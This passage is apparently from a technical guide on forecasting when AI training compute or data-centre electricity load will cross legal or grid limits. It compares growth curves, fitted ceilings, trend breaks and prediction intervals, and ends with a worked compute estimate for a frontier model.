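100 / (1 + 99/5) = 4.81 and 1,000 / (1 + 999/5) = 4.98

The two curves differ by less than 4%. Outsiders could not detect this difference, because even Epoch AI's most reliable class of compute estimates has an error interval of a factor of three. The table extends both curves further.

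| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 1.04 |
| 36 | 26.7 | 34.8 | 1.3 |
| 126 | 56 | 112 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 | 9.2 |

The curves differ by a factor of two only after the lower one has passed half its ceiling. How much the choice between them matters depends on the limit. If initial growth is 5x a year, the higher curve reaches a limit of 50 after 2.5 years and the lower one after 2.9, which is a tolerable difference. The higher curve reaches a limit of 200 after 3.4 years, but the lower one never reaches it.

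In principle, three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, but the growth may not be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling and only then slow. Even unlimited perfect data from below that point cannot distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. Fitting a logistic to such data still produces a ceiling, but the number comes from the assumed formula. The paper calls this "spurious certainty".

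For example, if the early users of a new technology behave differently from the people who adopt it later, early adoption figures contain no information about how many people will eventually use it.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) made about 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure the error in the fitted ceilings. As a rule of thumb, the fitted ceiling is within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

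Few AI series meet either condition. Once the data cover half the range, growth has already reached its steepest point, and a forecast of the slowdown is much less useful. Metered electricity data may be accurate to 10%, but outside estimates of training compute are not. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an "extremely wide" confidence region for the ceiling when the data come from only the early and middle parts of the curve.

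The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. After fitting logistic curves for 22 years, Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warned that every fitting program has this bias and that noisier data make it worse. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest plausible ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even so, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

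Sandberg and colleagues measured the bias in a small experiment. They took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all from before its steepest point, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average rose to 1.04, so outside knowledge of one parameter removed most of the error in another. (Single estimates were much less accurate than these averages.)

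They also noticed that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current value and the steepest point close to the present. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the steepest point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. A grid planner who takes the fitted ceiling literally will probably predict a crossing date that is too late, or no crossing at all, and so leave too little time to build.

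A recent dispute over AI capabilities depended on which curve was fitted to the data. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the same measurements for 15 leading models. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote, and they argued that a plateau was plausible.

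The two analyses measured error differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself for this curve, so the few latest and longest horizons largely determined the result. They acknowledged that this made their comparison of errors unfair, and offered the plateau as an alternative rather than a forecast.

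Later evidence has gone against an early plateau. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR staff member, reports that the software engineering forecasts the writer made for 2026 in mid-January looked much too conservative by February. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the leading score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

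### When a limit can serve as a ceiling

The ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate, but using the legal or grid limit in its place rules out a crossing before the forecaster has looked at any data, because the curve never quite reaches its ceiling. In 2024, for example, California was considering a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A forecaster who used that number as the ceiling would have predicted that no model would ever pass it. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025), xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025.

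To justify a ceiling, the forecaster has to explain what runs out, at what level, and how the shortage slows growth. According to Modis, a logistic curve requires something that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource. A legal threshold is not such a resource, and any claim that developers will stay below it to avoid the duties it triggers needs separate evidence.

Power supply does provide a mechanism for limiting growth, because chips cannot train anything without electricity. Epoch AI added up the power that its projected training runs would need in 2030, judged the total unreasonably high, and cut its assumed cost for the largest computing cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario. However, even if the limit in watts stays fixed, the corresponding limit in FLOP rises as newer chips perform more operations per unit of energy.

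Total compute may keep growing after one of its components reaches a ceiling. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that the product of several logistic curves keeps growing until the last curve flattens, if their steepest points are spaced out in time. For instance, if better chips become the main source of growth as spending levels off, total compute may show no plateau.

Fixed ceilings work better where something outside the data limits the quantity, such as the number of people who could use a product. In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) reviewed research on how new products spread and concluded that forecasts with a fixed saturation level estimated from data are hard to beat. That finding applies more directly to forecasts of AI users than to forecasts of training compute.

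### The fitting window

Even for an exponential, the result depends on which years the forecaster fits. A short window reflects recent conditions but leaves the slope very uncertain. The standard error of the slope triples when the window shrinks from six annual points to three. In the earlier example, with six estimates that each had a factor-of-10 interval, the 90% range around growth of 5x a year was 2.9x to 8.7x. With only three such estimates, the range would be from no growth to about 25x a year.

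With real data, the growth estimate also becomes less certain when it covers a shorter period. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. From February 2022 onwards, the central estimate was similar, at 4.4x, but the interval was 1.5x to 11.8x.

A long window, by contrast, may combine periods with different growth rates. The earlier figure of 5.3x a year for models in the top ten by compute, for instance, comes from fitting a single exponential to the whole period. If the fit allows the slope to change once, growth after 2018 is only 4.2x a year, and a tenfold gap takes 19 months to close instead of 17. The 4.2x estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute. If they are included, the rate after 2018 falls to 3.3x a year and the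 time needed to close the gap rises to 23 months, a larger effect than that of allowing the slope to change.

Some series are too short to offer much choice of growth curve. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents in five and a half months, then took another four months to reach 300,000, a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster using only the first step would have expected noticeably faster growth than occurred.

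Forecasters can check a growth curve based on few data points against construction plans. In November 2026 the largest known site had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Doubling every seven months would give about 6 million by then. Unless a larger site opens in time, the capacity of the largest site will grow more slowly than that.

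It helps to choose the window for a reason that does not depend on the fit. Epoch AI, for example, started its language-model series in June 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all later models use. Without such a reason, the forecaster can fit the curve to several windows and report the crossing date for each.

### Detecting a change of slope

To look for a break, a program fits a line to the logarithms on either side of each possible date and keeps the date with the smallest error. With many dates to try, it will nearly always find one that improves the fit a little, so the forecaster needs to test whether the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters.

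Epoch AI considered only breaks that left at least ten models on each side. It then repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets, each drawn at random from the original points with repeats allowed. For the top-ten models, the slowdown appeared in every resampled dataset, although the 90% interval for its date was almost three years wide.

The growth trend across all notable models had no clear break. An exponential with a change of slope did better than a simple one in 42% of the versions, and the 90% interval for the break date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period studied. The interval for growth after the break ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, because some versions put the break so late that only a small cluster of models determined the new slope.

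Health statisticians face the same problem with annual death rates, and they use the Joinpoint program to find changes in trend. By default, the program requires at least two observations between a break and either end of the data, according to *Guidance for Selecting Model Options* (Irimata, Bastian and colleagues, 2022). It also limits the number of breaks based on the length of the series. Taking logarithms can change the result too, because a quantity that grows by the same amount each year is a straight line on an ordinary scale but bends downward on a logarithmic one, which can look like a slowdown.

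No statistical test can reveal much about a change in growth that appears only in the last few data points. Sales of AI computing power may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. The data did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

A known mechanism can justify changing the slope of the growth curve before the data show a change. Training runs for leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that stop making economic sense. If total compute is growing 5x a year and nothing replaces the contribution from longer runs, growth will then fall to about 3.6x a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, so the forecaster should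 also keep a curve with no change in slope.

### Measures of fit in short series

R-squared, the most common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. It compares the curve with a flat line at the average, and when the data are rising, almost any rising curve can fit better than that line. METR's exponential had an R-squared of 0.98, but that did not settle the argument about a plateau. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten growth functions to epidemics of a sugarcane disease, and all ten had R-squared values above 0.95.

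Suppose the peak load of a region's data centres over five years was 2.0, 2.7, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.7 GW, and the region can supply 10 GW. The table shows several curves fitted to these figures. If a curve has a ceiling, the ceiling was set before fitting.

| Curve | R-squared | Years from the last reading to 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 23% a year | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 20 GW | 0.99 | 4.6 |
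| Gompertz, ceiling of 30 GW | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 12 GW | 0.99 | 7.1 |
| Linear, 0.67 GW a year | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 8 GW | 0.99 | never |

Information criteria also take account of the number of parameters. A widely used one, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln n

where n is the number of data points, S the sum of squared errors and p the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. In the example, the exponential and the best-fitting logistic differ by less than one point, which is no basis for a choice. The criterion is also an approximation for large samples, and how heavily it should penalise extra parameters is itself uncertain. For tests of a change of slope, the National Cancer Institute's *V 5.0* notes explain that a light penalty works better when the change is small and a heavier one when it is large. Analysts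 do not know the size in advance, so Joinpoint now uses a weighted mixture of the two.

A large difference in BIC can be misleading. Epoch AI fitted a straight line and an exponential to the number of notable models released each year with known training compute. On data from 2010 to 2024, the straight line had the lower (better) BIC, 59 against 71. Taken literally, that 12-point difference means odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the straight line. On data from 2000 onwards, the exponential did better by the same margin, 112 against 124. These odds assume that one of the two curves is right, and here the result depended mostly on the starting year.

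The straight line adds three or four models to the annual count each year and reaches 68 in 2030, while the exponential grows by 18% a year and reaches 162. The exponential would pass 100 models a year in 2028, and the straight line only around 2039. Epoch AI used the straight line for its conservative scenario. It chose the exponential for its median scenario, partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially. In a third scenario, it fitted an exponential only to data up to 2021, assuming that late reporting caused the small decline since then, and got 310 models in 2030.

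### Combining several curves

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested 29 growth models on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than the best one, which led them to combine forecasts. For crossing dates, a forecaster can do this in four steps:

1. Fit every candidate curve, and discard those that clearly miss the data.
2. Discard any curve without a plausible mechanism. Where two curves have the same mechanism, prefer the simpler one, since simpler models tended to forecast better in Meade and Islam's review.
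3. Give each remaining curve a weight, and publish the weights with the reasons for them.
4. Report the crossing date for each curve as well as the combined result.

For the region with the 10 GW limit, the outcome might look like this. The mechanisms and weights are illustrative.

| Curve | Mechanism | Years to 10 GW | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 23% a year | demand for computing keeps compounding | 3.5 | 40% |
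| The same demand, capped at 1 GW of new connections a year | the utility has too few crews and transformers | 5.2 | 30% |
| Exponential that slows to 12% a year now | a tax exemption for data centres ends | 6.5 | 20% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 8 GW | suitable sites run out | never | 10% |

The forecaster has dropped the straight line and the other S-curves, which fitted just as well but had no mechanism to justify them. With these weights, the chance of reaching 10 GW is 40% within five years and 70% within six, and the median is 5.2 years. The mean is undefined because one curve never reaches 10 GW. These figures include only the uncertainty about which curve is right, and adding a prediction interval for each curve would widen the range further.

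The forecast should include the date from each curve, because the weights are a judgement and a reader who disagrees with them can use the dates to recalculate the result. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon measurements, fits four curves that match the data about equally well and reports separately when each reaches tasks that would take a human 125 years. With exponential growth, the average estimate is July 2032. Two curves with accelerating growth give December 2029 and June 2030, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches that level.

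New data can then change the weights. Meade and Islam found that short-term forecasts are a good test of whether a model suits the process. For next year's peak load, the four curves in the example predict 5.9, 5.8, 5.4 and 5.3 GW. Suppose the meters record 5.9 GW, and readings typically scatter around the right curve by 0.2 GW. Multiplying each curve's weight by the likelihood of that reading under the curve raises the exponential to 58% and the capped curve to 40%, and leaves less than 2% for the other two together. One more year of good data would almost eliminate the plateau at 8 GW but barely help to distinguish a crossing in three and a half years from one in five.

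## Setting the uncertainty band and the range of crossing dates

The weights on the growth curves account only for uncertainty about which curve is right. Even on the right curve, growth varies from year to year, and the forecaster knows its average rate only roughly. A *prediction interval* accounts for both of these uncertainties by giving a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability (90% in the examples here).

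Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run grew by factors of 8, 5, 2, 2.5, 7.5 and 2.7 in six successive years and is now a tenth of the size that would meet a legal threshold. The drift is 1.39, or growth of 4x a year. At that rate, the largest run reaches the threshold in ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years and is 64 times its present size after three years.

### The interval around a fitted line

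The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the seven yearly values. At a future date T, the prediction interval extends above and below the line by

half-width = q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

where n is the number of values, t the year of each one, t̄ the average year and s the typical distance of the values from the line. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution, which is wider than the bell curve because s is itself an estimate from few points. Under the root, the 1 represents the scatter of the new value, 1/n the error in the height of the line, and the last term the error in its slope, which matters more the further the forecast reaches.

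In the example, s is 0.43 and q is 2.02. Three years after the last value, the half-width is 1.34, so the interval runs from the central forecast divided by 3.8 to 3.8 times that forecast.

A confidence band leaves out the 1 under the root. It shows where the trend line probably lies, and in the example it is a factor of 2.8 each way. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) distinguishes confidence intervals, which describe fixed but unknown quantities, from prediction intervals, which describe values that do not exist yet. The difference grows with the amount of data. With thousands of points, the confidence band would shrink almost to nothing, but a single new value would still scatter by a factor of 2 each way. Epoch AI's interval of 4.9x to 5.7x a year for the top ten models is a confidence interval for the average slope, so the next large model can easily fall outside a band drawn from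 it.

### Errors that carry over from year to year

*Forecasting and Model Evaluation* notes that prediction intervals for a fitted line assume independent errors with constant variance. If this year's value is far above the line, the interval for next year is still centered on the line. Errors in training compute are probably not independent, because a developer that builds an unusually large cluster still has it the following year, and its next run starts from that larger capacity.

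When deviations persist, the interval is too narrow for two reasons. The fitted line shifts towards each long run of high or low values, so the scatter around it looks smaller than it is. The formula also has no term for the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. If shocks do accumulate in the example series, the "90%" interval would contain the value three years ahead only about two-thirds of the time.

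The simplest model of accumulating shocks is the random walk with drift:

next year's logarithm = this year's logarithm + drift + shock

The yearly volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. In the example, K is about 0.6, so growth is between 2.2x and 7.3x in roughly two years out of three. The forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a fitted line.

*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note, derives the forecast error variance for a fixed line and a random walk, assuming the slope is known exactly. The variance is the same at every horizon for the fixed line but grows in proportion to the horizon for the random walk. According to the note, most economists consider the constant variance too optimistic.

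A heatwave raises peak load for only one summer, whereas a new data centre also raises it in later summers. A forecast of peak load may therefore need a random walk for underlying demand and an independent error for each year's weather.

### The error formula and its test

In practice the drift is also an estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, give the variance of the forecast error in logarithms as

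variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

where t is the horizon in years and m the number of yearly steps in the record. The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The t²/m comes from the error in the drift, because a mistake of K/√m in the yearly growth repeats every year. It becomes the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back.

With K = 0.6 and t = 3, a forecaster who treats the drift as known has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √3, or 1.04. Multiplying by 1.645 for a 90% interval and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of 5.5 above and below the central forecast. Estimating the drift from six steps raises the standard deviation to 0.6 × √4.5, or 1.27, and the factor to 8.1. But K is also estimated from those six steps, so the correct multiplier is 2.02, from the t distribution with m − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, which raises the factor to 13. The central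 forecast is 64 times the present value, and the interval runs from 5 to about 830 times.

Software does not always include the error in the drift. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman shows two functions in the same R package that fit this model, one of which leaves out that error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, chosen from 66 because their costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They repeatedly picked a past date, estimated drift and volatility from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

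The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. The reason appears to be that shocks came in runs, with a year of fast improvement tending to follow another. (Yearly averages can produce such a pattern even when the underlying shocks are independent.) To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries into the next year's step:

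variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to 0.63 matched the observed errors across all horizons. The same value had to be used for every technology because a single short series gives almost no information about θ. Using 0.63 in the example widens the factor from 13 to about 24, although the formula is only approximate with so few steps.

| Method | Factor each way after three years |
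|---|---|
| Confidence band for the fitted line | 2.8 |
| Prediction interval for the fitted line | 3.8 |
| Random walk, drift and volatility known | 5.5 |
| Random walk, drift estimated, volatility known | 8.1 |
| Random walk, both estimated from six steps | 13 |
| The same, with θ = 0.63 | 24 |

All six rows describe the same seven numbers. For a series that accumulates shocks, 13 is the reasonable starting point, and 24 shows how much a few good or bad years in a row could matter.

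It is less clear how far the test applies to compute and electricity. The test covered only costs, and Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that quantities produced are more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth. Also, none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as training compute has grown. The fastest, DNA sequencing, had a cost drift of −0.84 a year.

Six steps give a poor estimate of K, but Farmer and Lafond's data offer a check on it. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Extending their two fitted relationships to a drift of 1.39 gives volatilities of 0.64 and 1.07. Both are extrapolations, but if a record of three or four steps gave a volatility of 0.2 at this growth rate, the forecaster should suspect that those years happened to be unusually similar.

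### From a range of values to a range of dates

If a quantity follows a random walk with a known, positive drift and moves continuously, the time at which it first reaches the limit follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. The mean of this distribution is the gap divided by the drift, and its variance is gap × K² / drift³, with the gap measured in logarithms. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) uses the same distribution and mean for particles drifting towards a receiver.

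For the tenfold gap, the mean is still 1.7 years, and the standard deviation is √(2.303 × 0.36 / 2.664), or 0.56 years. The drift is cubed in the denominator, so slower growth makes the date much less certain. At 2x a year with the same volatility, the mean doubles to 3.3 years and the standard deviation rises to 1.6 years.

Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review the use of first-crossing times in medicine and engineering, where the event might be a death or the failure of a machine. They give the formula for the chance that the crossing has happened by a given date. Adapted to a quantity that rises towards a limit, it is

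P(crossed by t) = Φ((drift × t − gap) / (K√t)) + e^(2 × gap × drift / K²) × Φ(−(drift × t + gap) / (K√t))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below its argument. In the example, the chance is 8% after one year, 77% after two and 98% after three. The 90% range for the date runs from 0.9 to 2.7 years, with a median of 1.6. The late side is longer because a slow start leaves more of the gap to close.

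This distribution also suits a record, such as the largest training run so far, even though a record, unlike a random walk, can never fall. *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out that a running maximum first reaches any level at the same moment as the underlying process.

Estimating the drift and volatility from six steps widens the range of dates to between 0.8 and 3.3 years. The late end becomes seven months later, while the early end barely moves. If the true drift is lower than the estimate, growth is slower than expected in every year before the crossing.

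The effect is much larger when growth is slow compared with its volatility. Suppose the central estimate is 1.5x a year, again with K = 0.6 from six steps. The chance of not closing a tenfold gap within ten years would be 11% if the drift were known, but is 21% when the drift is estimated. There is an 8% chance that the true drift is zero or negative, in which case the apparent growth was luck.

If the drift is negative, the quantity may never reach the limit. Lee and Whitmore give the chance of ever reaching it as e^(−2 × gap × |drift| / K²), which is 28% for a drift of −0.1 in this example. Averaged over the possible drifts, the chance of no crossing is about 4%. The mean date is undefined when a crossing may never happen, so it is better to report the median, a range and the probability of no crossing within the planning period.

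### Misreading the band

The range of crossing dates can't be read from the points where the two edges of a widening 90% band meet the limit. In the example with estimated drift, the lower edge reaches the limit after 3.9 years, but 95% of crossings have happened by 3.3 years. Converting the band's width at one horizon into time is worse. At growth of 4x a year, a factor of 5.5 each way becomes 1.2 years each way, which would put the earliest plausible crossing five months from now. The correct figure with known drift is eleven months. The factor of 5.5 applies to a forecast three years ahead, but most crossings come earlier, when fewer shocks have accumulated.

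The edges of the band give the wrong crossing dates because they describe the chance of being above the threshold on a particular day. The chance of having crossed by that day is higher, since the quantity may have passed the threshold and fallen back. In the example, on the date when the central forecast reaches the threshold, the quantity has a 50% chance of being above it and a 57% chance of having crossed it.

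The gap can be much wider for electricity. If a region has a 30% chance of exceeding its capacity in each of three summers, and the summers are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is 66%. Chatfield gives the same warning about prediction intervals in general. If each of several successive months has a 95% interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%.

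Forecasters can also make a mistake when they convert logarithms back into ordinary units. The ends of the interval convert correctly, as Chatfield explains, but the average of the logarithms becomes the median of the quantity rather than its mean. The mean is higher because a few very large outcomes pull it up. In the example with known drift, the median after three years is 64 times the present value and the mean is 110 times. A forecaster who uses mean growth puts the crossing about two months too early. Averaging the six yearly growth factors directly has a similar effect, because their ordinary average is 4.6 rather than 4.

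Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because it does not depend on the estimate of volatility. The mean can become absurd, and it is infinite if the logarithm follows a Student's t distribution. But a planner who needs the expected total load of many sites has to use means, because the sites' medians don't sum to that total. The practical solution is to cap each site's load, for example at its connection capacity, before averaging.

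### Adding the other errors by simulation

The formulas so far treat the present value as exact and the growth curve as certain. Chatfield recommends simulation when no suitable formula exists. For a crossing date, each simulated future has five steps:

1. Draw a volatility. For a record of m steps, divide the estimated K² by a random chi-squared value with m − 1 degrees of freedom, multiply by m − 1, and take the square root.
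2. Draw a drift from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of the drawn volatility divided by √m.
3. Draw the true present value from the error interval of its estimate.
4. Choose a growth curve at random according to the published weights.
5. Follow the quantity forward with random shocks, and record when it first passes the limit or that it never does within the period.

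The forecast is the share of futures that have crossed by each date, after 10,000 or more repetitions. The table shows how the range in the example changes as each source of uncertainty is added. The third row assumes that the present value is known to within a factor of 3 and that every earlier value has the same error, which leaves the drift unchanged. The last row adds a 20% chance that growth has just slowed to 2x a year.

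| Uncertainty included | 5% have crossed by | Median | 95% have crossed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Also drift and volatility | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Also the present value | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Also a possible slowdown | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.3 years |

The median hardly moves, so a forecaster who publishes only a central date would see little reason to include any of this. But the late end of the range nearly doubles, mostly because of the possible slowdown.

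If the present value were known only to within a factor of 10, there would be a 5% chance that the largest run had already crossed the threshold. A forecast based on outside estimates can therefore validly give a crossing date in the past, and the simulation should allow for one.

Measurement errors that differ from year to year need more care, because they also affect the drift and the volatility. The estimated drift is the average yearly step, which depends only on the first and last values in the record. If the last value alone is twice the true figure, the forecast crossing date is eight months too early, rather than the six months (one doubling time) that would result if every value were twice the true figure.

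Independent errors also make the yearly steps look more volatile than they are. An independent factor-of-3 error in each value would by itself produce a volatility of 0.94, more than the 0.6 in the example, so the errors in such a series must be smaller than that or largely shared. Using the full 0.6 in the simulation and then adding independent measurement error would count some of the same noise twice. One sign of independent errors is that steps alternate between high and low, since overestimating a value raises the step leading to it and lowers the next.

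Some forecasters draw future shocks from the observed ones instead of from a bell curve. This method, which Chatfield calls resampling, can distort the results. With six observed steps, no simulated year could have growth below 2x or above 8x. Chatfield also cites a study of growth curves in which resampling produced intervals that were "far too narrow".

A simulation that checks the quantity once a year misses any crossing that reverses before the next check. The chance of such a crossing follows from a formula used in *Estimation in discretely observed diffusions killed at a threshold* (2010). If the quantity is at 74% of the limit at the start and end of a year and K is 0.6, the chance that it passed the limit in between is 61%. Monthly steps miss far fewer crossings.

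### How much the choice of curve adds

Most published intervals rest on the assumption that the chosen model is correct. Chatfield describes an example from the statistician David Draper in which ten economic models used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their intervals often differed widely, and none contained the actual price. In an audit, uncertainty about the future under the chosen model accounted for only about 20% of the total variance, yet analysts normally report only that part. Hyndman found that 95% intervals from a common family of smoothing methods contained between 71% and 87% of later values, a milder version of the same problem.

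Using several curves helps only if they can be wrong in different ways. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared two standard rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. One assumes that cost falls at a constant rate over time, and the other that it falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would have barely reduced the error. Two exponentials fitted to slightly different sets of AI models would also tend to miss together, whereas an exponential and a curve limited by power supply can miss in different ways.

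*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) distinguishes whether a model was right for the past from whether it will stay right. The data can help with the first question, but the 20% chance of a slowdown in the example is a judgement about the second. There is also some risk of counting slowdowns twice if the forecaster has already widened the band to match the errors Farmer and Lafond measured. They did not model breaks in trend, but several of their technologies had them, so those errors already include the effect. A forecaster using the wider band should add only slowdowns that have a specific cause, such as training runs reaching their maximum useful length.

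### Scenarios and probability intervals

A scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, such as faster adoption of AI or a shortage of grid equipment. The International Energy Agency, for example, publishes four scenarios for data-centre demand, named Base, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds. A scenario has no probability unless someone assigns one, so the range from a low to a high scenario is not a 90% interval.

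In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues estimated probabilities from such scenarios. They collected 15 published growth rates, including the agency's four, and ran 100,000 simulations from a 2025 load of 4.3 GW. Each simulation drew one rate at random for the years to 2030 and another for the years after. Utilities in the region expected about 14.3 GW by 2031. Only 218 simulations exceeded that, so the researchers gave the utilities' forecast a probability of less than 0.22%.

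That figure depends heavily on how the simulation was set up. Drawing from the list treats each published rate as equally likely, although four came from the agency and three from the consultancy McKinsey. The simulation also leaves out yearly shocks, so the load can never grow faster than the highest rate on the list.

The percentiles in the study imply that the first rate applied only until 2029. With that timing, even growth at the two highest rates, 27% and then 13.5% a year, reaches 14.4 GW in 2031, barely above the utilities' figure. If the first rate applied for one more year, any simulation that drew 27% would pass that figure, and the chance of passing it would be about 7%.

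The starting value matters even more. Manickaraj and colleagues note that utility filings may put the present load between 5.1 and 6.7 GW. If the simulations started from 6.7 GW and kept the same 10 GW of growth to the utilities' forecast, the chance would rise above 12%. The utilities' forecast may still be too high, but these simulations cannot show that the odds are 1 in 500.

To get probabilities from scenarios, a forecaster has to treat closely related scenarios as one, give each a weight, and add yearly shocks and an error in the starting value. The weights will be judgements, and Chatfield warns that intervals based on judgement also tend to be too narrow. Scenarios without weights are still useful for testing a plan. For example, a utility can check whether a new substation would be adequate under the Lift-Off scenario without deciding how likely that scenario is.

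## Forecasting the largest training run from its parts

A possible slowdown widened the illustrative range of crossing dates more than any other uncertainty, and past totals give little warning of one. For training compute, a forecaster can look for a slowdown in advance by splitting the total into parts and asking how long each part can keep growing. The parts are those of the European Commission's hardware-based estimate:

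training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × duration

The growth factors of the parts multiply in the same way. Since 2018, the number of chips in leading runs has grown about 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the duration of runs 1.53x, according to Epoch AI. These multiply to 3.6x, while training compute grew 4.2x. The figures differ because Epoch has chip data for some models and durations for others. Utilisation may contribute a further factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models have a figure for it. When one part stops growing, the forecaster divides the total growth factor by that part's factor. For example, if runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2x a year to 2.7x.

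### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, but the number of chips is roughly known. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at "~100K+" of its Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the first on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The article treats Huang's number as a count of server racks, which cannot be right. Each rack of this type holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million, with about ten times the computing power of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

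The other three parts have to be assumed. With a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, 35% utilisation and 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds), the total is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP

or about 8 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 is a quarter higher. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch may have started from the same remarks about the chips. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

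| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| 30% utilisation | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 180 days | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.5 × 10^27 |

The last two changes are quite plausible. An unofficial tracking page, *GPT 6*, dates Astra's pre-training from about January to July 2026, with reinforcement learning continuing into late August, although some chips may not have run the whole time. The assumed peak speed is for 16-bit numbers, and chips run about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Astra may therefore have passed 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch's estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 or 10, the chance that it has is a little under half.

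### The 5x trend and the newest records

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. In an earlier analysis, it recommended 4x to 5x as a baseline for forecasts, adjusted for bottlenecks and speed-ups.

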